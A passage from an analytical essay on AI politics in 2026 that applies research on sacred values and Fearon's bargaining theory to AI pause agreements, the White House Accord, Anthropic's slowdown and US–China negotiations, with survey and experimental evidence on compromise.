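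Voters have not yet divided along party lines over AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of Labow's respondents chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

Politicians are further apart. The Republican-led Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it, while Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). If voters follow their leaders, a view on AI could become a sign of party membership. Each side would then have a rival group to feel threatened by, the part of Sheikh and colleagues' account that is mostly missing from AI disputes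 so far.

But the Senate's rules encourage compromise. Democrats will have 55 or 56 seats and need 60 votes to pass most bills, so they will have to win over a few Republicans. The two parties have already worked together on the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass something stronger.

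### AI in the 2026 midterms

AI was a newly prominent issue in the November elections. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Governments can address all of these concerns without deciding whether anyone should build superhuman AI. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

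Commentators disagree about how much this affected the results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, while Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Huang (2026), in *国际观察丨美国中期选举*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that voters in a Pew poll ranked AI only 11th in importance among 16 issues, which supports Hashim's view. AI could still have become a much more prominent issue than it was, even if it matters less to most voters than the economy.

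Voters restricted data centres almost everywhere they had a direct say, in more than 30 localities across nine states, but some measures were more permanent than others. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter, which makes it harder for a later council to bargain it away. Voters in Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large developers that want tax breaks. Other places passed moratoriums, which can expire.

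Huang also cites polls in which just over 40% of voters opposed new data centres in the country, while more than 70% opposed them near their own community. People who thought data centres were wrong in principle should oppose them everywhere. The gap of about 30 points suggests that many opponents would be satisfied if the data centres were built elsewhere.

### Protests and violence

A few dramatic protests can't establish that positions on AI are hardening. Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic shows how strongly one person felt, and Stop AI has since softened its slogans.

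A rise in threats and attacks would be poor evidence that values were becoming sacred. In the surveys on guns and abortion, people's willingness to sacrifice themselves depended more on how strongly they identified with the cause than on whether they would trade it away. The excluded men in Barcelona became more willing to fight for values, but not detectably less willing to trade them away. Police and AI companies should therefore worry about people who feel humiliated or who have built their identity around the cause, even if they would accept a compromise.

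### People who changed their minds

Some prominent people have changed their views as the facts changed. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

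Patel changed a forecast, though, and a person can revise a forecast without giving up a sacred value. Someone who believes that nobody should ever build a superhuman mind could read the same news about mathematics, shorten their timeline and oppose the project as firmly as before. A better example would be an opponent who dropped their opposition after accepting new evidence of safety, or a supporter who agreed to wait after accepting new evidence of danger.

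Some company leaders have moved in that second direction. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Calling for a slowdown is easier than slowing down, so this is only modest evidence of flexibility. Hashim also expects AI companies to tone down their opposition to regulation, because they don't want to upset the new Congress and a Democrat might win the presidency in 2028. If he is right, their position depends on its consequences for them, as we would expect of an ordinary preference.

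Coalitions across party lines are weaker evidence that positions on AI are flexible than they may appear. The churches and trade unions behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration show that concern about AI isn't limited to one political group. But on Hanson's theory, a shared sacred cause could be what holds such different groups together, so a broad coalition might be harder to bargain with than a narrow one.

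The most direct way to find out whether positions are hardening would be to ask the same people every year whether any benefit, or any evidence of safety, could change their minds. The follow-up by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues suggests this is feasible. Researchers would need to ask separately about AI products, data centres and superhuman AI, and to include people who want superhuman AI built. It would be better to start before positions harden because, as Sheikh and colleagues point out, nobody yet knows how a value stops being sacred.

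## When AI agreements fail, are sacred values the cause?

Sacred values probably haven't caused most failures of AI agreements so far. Negotiations can fail even when everyone would gain from a deal and nobody holds anything sacred, often because the parties can't trust each other to keep the deal. That explanation fits much of what went wrong in AI negotiations in 2025 and 2026. Sacred values could still block agreements through voters. In experiments, voters turn against politicians who are willing to compromise on moral issues, but nobody appears to have run such an experiment about superhuman AI.

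### How a deal that suits everyone can fail

War is so wasteful that two countries should nearly always be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fail to find one. In his simplest example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Or they can fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player (half of $100, minus $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

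More generally, suppose the first player would win a fight with probability p, and fighting would cost the players c₁ and c₂ as shares of the prize. If neither player likes gambling, the zone of possible agreement includes every deal that gives the first player a share between

p − c₁ and p + c₂

In the example, the zone runs from 30% to 70%. It widens as fighting becomes more damaging, so a disaster that both sides fear should make a deal easier to find.

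Fearon gives three reasons why the players might still fight. The first is that each player has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. If both are certain they would win, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies them both. The second is a commitment problem, in which a player would gain by breaking the deal later and so can't credibly promise to keep it. The third is that the prize may be impossible to divide, like a throne.

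Fearon finds the third reason less convincing, because players can add money, trade one issue for another or take turns. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When players don't divide a prize, he thinks domestic politics is usually the obstacle. For example, the rival candidates for the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War could in theory have alternated as king, but nobody at home would have accepted it. Powell (2006) argues that the problem with indivisible prizes is really one of commitment. The players could draw lots for the throne to avoid a war, but the loser might fight anyway.

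### Two developers and a pause

Suppose two developers are competing for a market worth $100 billion. If both race to build superhuman AI, or both pause and build it later, each can expect half the market. If only one races, it takes the whole market. A joint pause would cost each developer $20 billion in delayed income. If either races, both expect to lose money from accidents. The table shows each developer's total gain or loss under two estimates of those accident losses.

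| What happens | Expected harm of $40 billion | Expected harm of $80 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | +$30 billion | +$30 billion |
| Both race | +$10 billion | −$30 billion |
| It races and its rival pauses | +$60 billion | +$20 billion |
| It pauses and its rival races | −$40 billion | −$80 billion |

Both developers prefer a joint pause to a race. But a developer that expects $40 billion of harm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, the developer gains $60 billion by racing and $30 billion by pausing. If the rival races, it gains $10 billion by racing and loses $40 billion by pausing. The rival therefore has no reason to trust its promise to pause unless someone can check that it has paused.

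Inspections could make the promise credible. Suppose that when inspectors catch one side secretly racing, its rival starts racing too, so the cheater ends up with $10 billion. If inspectors catch 60% of cheaters, cheating is worth an average of 0.6 × $10 billion + 0.4 × $60 billion = $30 billion, the same as keeping the deal. If they catch more than 60%, keeping the deal is worth more. A $50 billion fine for cheaters who are caught would lower that threshold to 30%.

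A developer that expects $80 billion of harm has no wish to cheat, since it prefers a joint pause to racing alone. But it can't see whether its rival feels the same way. If q is the probability that the rival keeps its word, pausing is better only when

30q − 80(1 − q) > 20q − 30(1 − q)

which means q must be above about 83%. So two developers who would both honour a pause might race because neither is sure enough of the other. Asking the rival doesn't help much, because a developer that planned to cheat would make the same promise.

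If the expected harm rises to $120 billion, the required confidence falls to 50%. But no amount of harm makes it worth pausing when the rival is certain to race, because the developer suffers the accidents either way. This holds only if one racer is as dangerous as two. If a second racer made an accident more likely, a sufficiently worried developer would pause alone.

Neither developer in the example holds anything sacred. To an outsider they might look like hypocrites, because they warn of disaster while hurrying towards it. *The MisAnthropic Statement* made this complaint about Anthropic. The model shows that such behaviour needn't be hypocrisy, but it doesn't rule it out, since a company that cared only about profit could act the same way.

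### Where a sacred value would come in

A sacred value could make the prize indivisible. Fearon's remedies, such as payments and lotteries, wouldn't work on people who find them offensive. An offer of money might insult them, and tossing a coin for Jerusalem would probably be as taboo as selling it. Powell's argument has the same limit, because it assumes the players would accept a lottery if they trusted each other to respect the result.

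Voters could also stop a leader from agreeing to a pause, even if she holds nothing sacred herself. In the $40 billion case, each side gains $20 billion if both pause instead of racing. If two governments had to sign the pause, and a leader expected to lose support she valued at $25 billion by signing, she would refuse even with perfect inspections.

Some agreements fail because one party is happy without a deal, rather than because bargaining broke down. These explanations can look the same to outsiders, but a different remedy should work for each.

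| Why there is no deal | What should help |
|---|---|
| The parties don't know each other's strength or intentions | Reliable information, or signals too costly to fake |
| A party would gain by breaking the deal later | Inspections and penalties |
| A party holds the thing at issue sacred | A symbolic concession, but not money |
| Voters would punish a leader for compromising | Waiting for a leader who won't face those voters again |
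| A party prefers having no deal | Making life without a deal worse for it |

### Do voters punish compromise?

In *No Compromise*, Ryan (2017) tested whether people who see an issue as a matter of right and wrong are less willing to accept a compromise on it. In one study, 1,610 people gave their views on five political issues, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard*. They rated how important each issue was to them, how directly it affected them, and how strong their moral conviction about it was. People who moralized an issue were less supportive of compromise on it, whether or not their position was extreme.

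Another study asked a nationally representative sample of 1,345 Americans about Social Security, the public pension. They compared two congressional candidates who shared their view on cutting benefits, only one of whom would negotiate on a related tax proposal. On a 0-to-1 scale, the most moralized attitudes lowered the preference for the flexible candidate by 0.11 compared with the least moralized. Having an extreme position lowered it by 0.13. How important or personally relevant people found the issue made no detectable difference.

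Ryan then offered the same people real money, on the condition that a group on the other side would receive a donation. The donation would go to the conservative Tea Party Patriots for people who opposed cuts, and to the liberal Progressive Change Campaign Committee for people who supported them. He randomly assigned people with no preference to one of the two versions.

| For the participant | For the opposing group | Chose this (Tea Party version) | Chose this (Progressive version) |
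|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 65% | 44% |
| $1 | $0.50 | 5% | 10% |
| $2 | $2 | 7% | 11% |
| $3 | $3.50 | 2% | 3% |
| $4 | $5 | 21% | 32% |

Turning down $4 can be sensible for someone who thinks a $5 donation to the Tea Party would do harm. The second row is harder to explain that way, because anyone could take the dollar, give it to their own side and leave that side 50 cents ahead. Few people took the dollar, though perhaps many didn't think it was worth the trouble. The think tank R Street says this experiment perfectly sums up Washington's problem, which seems too strong. People with moralized attitudes were more likely to refuse the money, but the evidence was borderline, with p-values of 0.05 to 0.08.

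All three results are also correlations. Ryan measured people's moral convictions instead of changing them, so something else about these people might explain their dislike of compromise.

*Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (Delton, DeScioli and Ryan, 2019) reports three bargaining experiments with real payoffs. As the researchers explain in The Conversation's *The shutdown took so long to end*, participants played legislators and negotiated with someone who disagreed with them about a policy. Both earned money only if they made a deal, and each earned more if the opponent conceded more. On road tolls, which few people moralize, 72% of pairs reached a deal, compared with only 60% on funding for stem cell research.

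Participants in the game couldn't break a deal once they had made it, so a commitment problem can't explain the failures. Yet 28% of pairs failed to agree even on road tolls, probably because they misjudged how little the other person would accept. The failure rate for stem cell funding was 40%. If the two policies differed only in moral significance, morality would account for the 12-point difference, or less than a third of the stem cell failures. The policies differ in other ways too, but Delton and colleagues also found that people with stronger moral convictions bargained harder, independently of how extreme their views were. Having a personal stake in the policy didn't affect how hard people bargained.

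The policies in the game were fictional, and real legislators also have to worry about their voters. *Humanitarianism, Egalitarianism, and Public Support for Political Compromise* cites research suggesting that public resistance to compromise gives lawmakers a reason to refuse it. Partisan media may add to the pressure. Drawing on studies of the 2020 and 2022 US elections, Suh (2025) reports that using such media may make people less willing to support politicians who compromise with the other party.

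Most pairs did reach a deal on stem cells, so the experiments suggest that moralizing an issue makes agreement harder but not impossible. It isn't clear that voters would punish a compromise over superhuman AI, since large majorities in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control and might welcome a law that partly achieved that. Researchers could test this by adapting Ryan's survey to describe two candidates who both want to ban superhuman AI, one of whom would settle for strict conditions, and asking opponents of AI which one they prefer.

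### What the White House Accord settled

The main American agreement of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, limits very little. It covers the companies' internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines when the six companies signed it in September, but they agreed on some at a meeting with the government on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

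By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also announce by then how it will introduce controls, including ones that stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

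None of these commitments requires anyone to give up building superhuman AI, so the Accord isn't evidence that the parties would compromise on that. The companies also had practical reasons to sign. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

The Accord could help with trust if it told each company what the others were doing. In the worked example, a developer needs to know about its rival's conduct, but the Accord's deadlines cover only hiring an auditor, not showing rivals the findings. A penalty for breaking the promises would also help. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the Accord leaves room for later legislation, and Open Magazine says the White House is considering whether to give it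 legal force. If companies that signed voluntarily then fought a law requiring the same things, that would suggest they wanted to be able to break their promises.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which seems to fit the model's prediction for a company that expects its rivals to keep going. A company that held the commitment sacred would presumably have kept it despite the disadvantage, so the decision is also some evidence that Anthropic treated it as an ordinary policy.

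But Anthropic might have dropped the promise just because it wanted the money. Offering it a joint pause, with heavy penalties and inspections that catch most cheats, would test this. A company kept from pausing only by its rivals should sign, so one that still refused would have to be putting profit, or something else, above the pause.

Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

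This decision was unilateral, so nobody had to trust anyone. It doesn't contradict the model either, because a six-week delay is a much smaller loss than leaving the market to a rival. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

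A delay can also signal that a company is willing to stop. Giving up six weeks of training makes that willingness a little more believable than a promise alone would. If rivals responded with their own delays, confidence could rise towards the 83% that the cautious developer in the example needs. If they used the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic would have less reason to delay again.

### Why Congress hasn't acted

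American companies shouldn't need to trust each other, because Congress could require them all to pause or accept inspections. In Fearon's account, countries face commitment problems partly because they have no higher authority over them, whereas companies in one country share a government. So the commitment problem between developers doesn't explain why federal legislation has stalled.

Missing information may be part of the reason AI agreements fail, because it's hard to negotiate with an administration whose position is partly secret. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, they argued that lawmakers need "full access" to the framework to write safety rules into law.

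A simpler explanation is that the people in charge didn't want a law. Trump and the Republican majority mostly preferred to promote AI, so they could accept having no deal. Democrats could hope for better terms after the midterm elections.

The new Congress will provide evidence about why AI legislation stalled. If it stalled because Republican leaders were content without it, a bill with broad support should move faster under Democratic leadership, at least until it reaches Trump's desk. If it stalled because voters punish compromise, Republicans should avoid even modest bills such as the FRONTIER Act, and those who support that bill should lose ground with their own voters. Votes alone won't show which explanation is right, because a senator may also oppose a bill out of loyalty to Trump or to please donors. It would help to know whether retiring senators, who have less to fear from voters,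 are more willing to compromise.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have no agreement that limits the development of superhuman AI. The commitment problem is severe between them because neither government can take the other to court, and each would want to check what happens inside the other's data centres. Inspections might reveal cheating, but the inspected country could fear exposing its secrets.

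Superhuman AI also creates a commitment problem that inspecting today's systems can't solve. Suppose the leading country promises to share the gains once it has built superhuman AI. By then it may be so powerful that nobody can make it keep the promise, so the other country has little reason to accept. In Fearon's explanation of preventive war, a declining country attacks because its rising rival can't commit to being generous later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies his model to AI, concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. An ordinary voter who holds nothing sacred could likewise turn down a dividend from future AI profits because they doubt the promise will be kept.

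A deal could also fail because both governments expect to win the race, which makes each like a player who values the fight at $80. New information about who is ahead could change those expectations, but the country that learned it was winning might lose interest in a limit.

The way American officials talk hints at something closer to a sacred value. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes Michael Kratsios speaking of "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". Iran's leaders used similar language about their nuclear programme before they accepted limits on it. An American negotiator might likewise reject a world regulator but accept a treaty between two countries.

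An actual offer would distinguish between these explanations better than speeches can. One government could propose a limit with inspections that experts in both countries considered reliable. If the other government agreed in principle but argued about how many inspectors to allow, distrust would probably be the main obstacle. If it refused to allow any inspectors, the first government could repeat the offer with a symbolic concession, such as a formal statement that each country keeps full authority over its own AI. If the other government then became willing to accept inspectors, that would suggest a sacred value was involved, especially if offers of extra money or trade had only made it refuse more angrily.

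### Who was at the table

Most of the people who made these decisions do not talk in absolutes. Elon Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI met Trump on the day of the Accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump later put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of his AI task force, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban, was not included, and neither were the pastors who see AI as a rival to God.

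Nobody asked Stop AI to sign these agreements, so it can't have wrecked them by refusing. Its absence probably made the Accord easier to reach. Unlike the settlers and refugees in the peace-deal surveys, absolutists about superhuman AI may not yet have the power to wreck an agreement. They could gain it by electing enough senators to block a bill, or by persuading a president that any compromise would lose too many votes. A law that permitted superhuman AI under strict conditions would give them something specific to oppose.

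## Which framings keep bargaining possible?

A deal on superhuman AI is most likely to remain possible under framings that let each side keep its principle and argue about dates, tests and thresholds. Examples are a ban until developers meet stated conditions and a limit on specific abilities. Calling a delay murder, or describing AI as a race that one country must win, leaves much less room. These judgements are mostly inference. Researchers have run experiments on symbolic concessions, on recasting taboo trade-offs and on arguing without moral language, but never about superhuman AI. For several other techniques, the only evidence is historical cases chosen by the people who recommend them.

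### Apologies and other symbolic concessions

Israel was desperately short of money after its founding in 1948, but it refused to ask Germany directly for compensation for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly declared its contrition. In September 1951 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, acknowledged the "immeasurable suffering" of the Jews in a speech to parliament. Atran and Axelrod call this concession half-hearted because he also claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes. It was still enough to start a reconciliation, and reparations followed.

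After the speech, a payment that could have looked like the price of forgiveness looked more like a debt that Germany admitted owing. Not everyone was persuaded, and protesters threw stones at Israel's parliament in January 1952 while it debated taking the money.

Symbolic concessions have better experimental support than Atran and Axelrod's other techniques, because they reduced outrage among absolutists in the surveys of settlers, refugees and students. Political leaders wanted more than symbolic concessions. Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007), in *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, asked Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, whether he would consider a two-state solution if Hamas and the other main Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He said yes, but also wanted new Palestinian textbooks and a border that put Israel's main airport out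 of range of shoulder-fired missiles. A symbolic concession may therefore help start a negotiation but not be enough to settle it.

A poor apology can do harm. In 1995 Japan set up a fund for women it had forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War, but stressed that the money came from citizens, not the government. Taiwan and South Korea rejected the payments because Japan hadn't clearly accepted responsibility. Atran and Axelrod suggest testing an apology in private first, as Germany did when it negotiated the text of Adenauer's speech.

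A company could admit that it began work on superhuman AI without asking the public, and that the public has a right to refuse it. Campaigners for a ban could acknowledge that people may die because a delay holds back better medicine. Neither statement would transfer money or change what anyone may build, but each would be hard for some people to make. Atran and Axelrod point out that a concession is easy only when it doesn't compromise the giver's core values, and someone who agrees with Andreessen that slowing AI is murder can't readily grant a right to slow it. The company would also have to act consistently, because if it recognised the public's right to refuse and then lobbied against every bill that would let the public do so, the admission would probably make people angrier.

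### Vague principles and trimmed ones

During the Second World War, the United States promised to accept nothing less than unconditional surrender, while Japan's government insisted on preserving the emperor. The Americans then made clear that they would allow him to keep his title and his liberty, so both governments could say they had kept their word. Atran and Axelrod think this kind of ambiguity is useful because people can hold a value firmly and still be flexible about what it requires. But the example is weak evidence for the effect of wording, because Japan had also just suffered two atomic bombings and a Soviet invasion.

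"Human control" could serve the same purpose in an AI agreement. A company might take it to mean that a person can always shut the system down, while Benanti might take it to mean that a person makes every decision about life and death. Both could sign a preamble that affirmed it. But the clauses that inspectors enforce would need exact language. A developer deciding whether to pause needs confidence that its rival will pause too, and it can't have much if the rival may define pausing for itself. "Superintelligence" would be an especially bad word to leave undefined, because US politicians already use it in several senses.

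Negotiators can also ask each side to drop claims that are false or out of date. In May 2007, Atran and his colleagues proposed that Hamas renounce an article in its covenant that cites *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, and that Israel renounce the old slogan "a land without people for a people without land". Leaders on both sides acknowledged that these claims were false and said that hearing the other side renounce its claim could be a psychological breakthrough. Fighting in Gaza then ended the discussion.

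Later events give little support to that hope. In 2017 Hamas published a new statement of principles that left out the *Protocols*, but it didn't formally revoke the old covenant, and Israel's government dismissed the document as a deception. Softening a position may work only if the other side sees an explicit renunciation, and even then it may take a long time. A mediator in Northern Ireland told Atran and Axelrod that the process took nine years there.

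Stop AI could drop its requirement that regulators believe the control problem is impossible to solve, and still campaign for a ban. Andreessen could argue for speed without including "trust and safety" in his list of labels for the campaign against technology. Both would keep their goals and give their opponents more reason to think they could be influenced by evidence. Nobody has tested whether such changes would make a deal more likely.

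### Postponing a goal

People may agree to postpone something they would never agree to give up. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, accepted a partition of Palestine that left Israel without Jerusalem or the biblical land of Judea, because he wanted a state first. Atran and Axelrod describe this as putting values in a provisional order. Later in life, Ben-Gurion argued against settling the West Bank and Gaza, so his postponement became closer to a change of goal. But many Israelis now regard keeping East Jerusalem and the West Bank, which Israel captured in 1967, as sacred.

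A related technique is to shift the context, so that a value still holds in principle but doesn't apply here and now. Hamas's founder, Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, offered Israel a ten-year *hudna*, or provisional armistice, in return for full withdrawal from the land it captured in 1967. He said at various times that the parties could renew it for 30, 40 or 100 years, though it would never mean recognising Israel. A former head of Israel's internal security agency thought a truce on the right terms could allow dialogue. Many other Israelis suspected Hamas would use the time to prepare an attack, and no such agreement followed.

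Both techniques suit the dispute over superhuman AI unusually well, because many of the people who want it stopped and some who want it built could accept a delay. A prohibition might lapse after ten years unless governments renewed it. People who want a permanent ban could vote for renewal every time, and the companies could plan for the day it ended, without either side having to say that the other was right.

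The suspicion about the *hudna* would apply here too. Opponents would worry that companies were using the ten years to stockpile chips and refine their methods, so the agreement could limit preparation as well as training. Companies would worry that governments would renew the ban out of habit, so it could require a larger majority for each renewal, although a committed opponent might see that as a promise to build superhuman AI eventually.

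### Choosing whom to blame

In early 2008, Israel held both Hamas, which controlled Gaza, and the rival Palestinian party Fatah responsible for rockets fired by militants in Gaza. Atran and Axelrod argue that this made sense only if Fatah could restrain Hamas. If it couldn't, Israel was punishing a group whose own restraint was keeping the West Bank fairly quiet. They recommend deciding whom to hold responsible partly by asking what each choice would encourage. Israel didn't try the alternative, so the case illustrates their reasoning but doesn't show that it works.

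If an activist attacked an AI company's office and the government blamed the whole movement, it would penalise PauseAI, which forbids even peaceful civil disobedience, and give PauseAI's members less reason to keep to that rule. Similarly, if one company secretly broke a pause, blaming the whole industry would remove the other companies' reason to comply. Blaming a whole group makes sense when its members can police one another. AI companies might be able to do that if they shared information about suspicious chip purchases, but a protest group has little control over a stranger who shares its fears.

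### From taboo to tragic

When campaigners say that companies are risking everyone's lives for profit, any compromise sounds like selling lives. If they instead weighed the deaths AI might cause against the deaths a delay might cause, the policy might be the same, but the trade-off would be tragic, and a politician who accepted it would no longer look corrupt.

Tetlock's work supports the general idea, since people often went along with a taboo trade-off after someone recast it. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, tested a related way of recasting business decisions. In one experiment, people objected less to a church outsourcing prayers to India when the church explained that everyone belongs to God's community and that Indian and American priests are equals. People were also outraged when a drug company raised the price of one successful drug to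 cover its losses on another, but hardly minded when a software company did something similar. The public may therefore hold AI companies to a stricter standard once it sees them as guardians of human safety, which is how the companies often present themselves.

Recasting has limits, even when it addresses people's stated objections. Tetlock also asked people who opposed markets in organs and babies whether they would still object if the poor had vouchers to buy them, everyone had a generous guaranteed income, and every other method had failed. About 60% were still opposed, according to Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo*.

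Recasting can also weaken a taboo that society would rather keep. Dolan (2013) argues in *Unthinkable and Tragic* that taboos on certain weapons may stop constraining individuals when they conflict with another norm. He examines General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, who in 1945 raised the idea of using gas against Japanese troops to save American soldiers. An AI company could do the same by describing every product delay as a delay to a cure.

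One way to test the claim that delaying superhuman AI would lead to deaths is to ask whether narrower AI could find the same medicines safely. If it could, the choice would again be mostly between safety and profit. Another is to ask the speaker how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be justified. Someone who really sees the choice as tragic should be willing to argue about the amount.

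How long a leader deliberates also matters. In the hospital stories, long deliberation improved Robert's reputation only when his choice was tragic. A government that presented AI policy as a tragic choice might therefore benefit from a long public inquiry, but people who still thought the government was weighing lives against money could see the inquiry as shameful.

### Arguing without moral language

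Most campaigners on both sides argue in moral terms. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) tested whether moral arguments make compromise harder. In three experiments, American adults read about a data technology, either police tools for crime surveillance or a hiring algorithm. Some read only a neutral description. Others also read arguments against the technology, which were either moral, with words like "harmful" and "immoral", or practical, with words like "costly" and "unfeasible". Participants then rated how closely their view was connected to their core moral beliefs.

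The moral and practical arguments reduced support for the technology by similar amounts, between 0.42 and 0.78 standard deviations compared with people who had read only the neutral description. But they had opposite effects on moral conviction, as the table shows (also in standard deviations).

| | Crime surveillance | Hiring algorithm, first test | Hiring algorithm, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
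| Participants | 2,151 | 1,590 | 1,015 |
| Moral argument | +0.24 (harm), +0.16 (liberty) | +0.22 | +0.55 |
| Practical argument | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

The reductions are small, and the first isn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), though their consistency across three samples is more impressive. With the largest reduction, a randomly chosen person who read the practical argument would have a weaker moral conviction than one who read the neutral text about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

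The final experiment also measured compromise, using a game played for real money. Participants chose a policy on the hiring algorithm and earned something only if a person with the opposite view chose the same one. Those who had read the moral argument conceded less than those who had read the neutral text (a difference of 0.16 standard deviations) and were more supportive of a political candidate who refused to negotiate. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had expected the practical argument to make people more willing to compromise, but it made no detectable difference in the game. On this evidence, practical arguments avoid some of the harm that moral ones do to bargaining, but are no better for it than a neutral text.

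They may also fail with the people who matter most in a negotiation. Luttrell and Togans (2021) cite studies in which people with moralized attitudes were harder to persuade and resisted pressure to conform to a group. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, moral arguments were more persuasive than practical ones for people whose view was already a moral one, but practical arguments were more persuasive for everyone else. So a speech that moves committed activists could harden undecided listeners. *Framing Morality*, a review of such experiments, adds that moral appeals sometimes backfire with people who know little about an issue or whose ideology conflicts with the message.

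Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested only arguments against a technology, so their results are better evidence of how campaigns create opponents than of how companies could calm them. A campaigner who talked only about the cost and unreliability of superhuman AI would leave out the main reason for wanting to stop it, the risk of extinction. Practical language would fit better in talks over details, such as how many inspectors a pause needs or how long an audit should take. A negotiator could make the moral case once at the start and then discuss these details without returning to it.

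### What peers think

The brain-scanning study *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* tested whether people become less militant when they believe that others in their community are less militant than they are. Its participants were 30 men from Barcelona's Pakistani community who supported the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba. Each rated from 1 to 7 how willing he was to fight and die for each of 12 values, six of them sacred to him. The researchers then showed him invented ratings, which they presented as his community's average. Some matched his own ratings and others were two points lower.

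When the men rated the values again, they moved towards the lower figures. The effect was large by the usual standards of psychology (a partial eta squared of 0.217), and the researchers found no difference in its size between sacred and ordinary values. The men reported more outrage when their peers seemed lukewarm about a sacred value, but they still lowered their ratings. The values remained sacred, and when the researchers reached 18 of the men again six months later, nearly all the same values still qualified.

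Ratings for sacred values averaged 6.6 out of 7 at the start, so they had far more room to fall than to rise. Comparing them with ratings for values on which peers supposedly agreed mostly solves this problem. The men gave their second ratings straight after the scan, so it's less clear how long the change lasted.

A government couldn't responsibly invent opinion figures, but campaign groups could publish true ones. If most members of a group that demands a permanent ban would accept a conditional one, learning this might make the members most willing to wreck a deal less willing to do so. The information would have to come from their own side. The study didn't test figures from an opponent, but activists would probably respond differently to a survey of their views paid for by an AI company. The technique is also better suited to preventing violence than to reaching agreement, because the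 men in the study who became less willing to die for a value did not become more willing to trade it.

### How other conflicts ended

Peace campaigners often point to Northern Ireland, where the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 ended 30 years of violence. Shulman, Reifen-Tagar and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes*, tested whether learning about this example helps. In four experiments, Jewish Israelis watched a three-minute video about either the Northern Irish peace process or tourism in Belfast. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought conflicts can change and how much they supported concessions to the Palestinians.

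| When | People | Conflicts can change (tourism → peace video) | Support for concessions (tourism → peace video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2021 | 178 | 4.45 → 5.05 | 2.89 → 3.46 |
| February 2022 | 440 | 4.38 → 4.86 | 4.48 → 4.41 (not significant) |
| May 2022 | 473 | 4.41 → 4.77 | 4.14 → 4.58 |
| August 2024 | 408 | 4.29 → 4.85 | 4.02 → 4.22 (not significant) |

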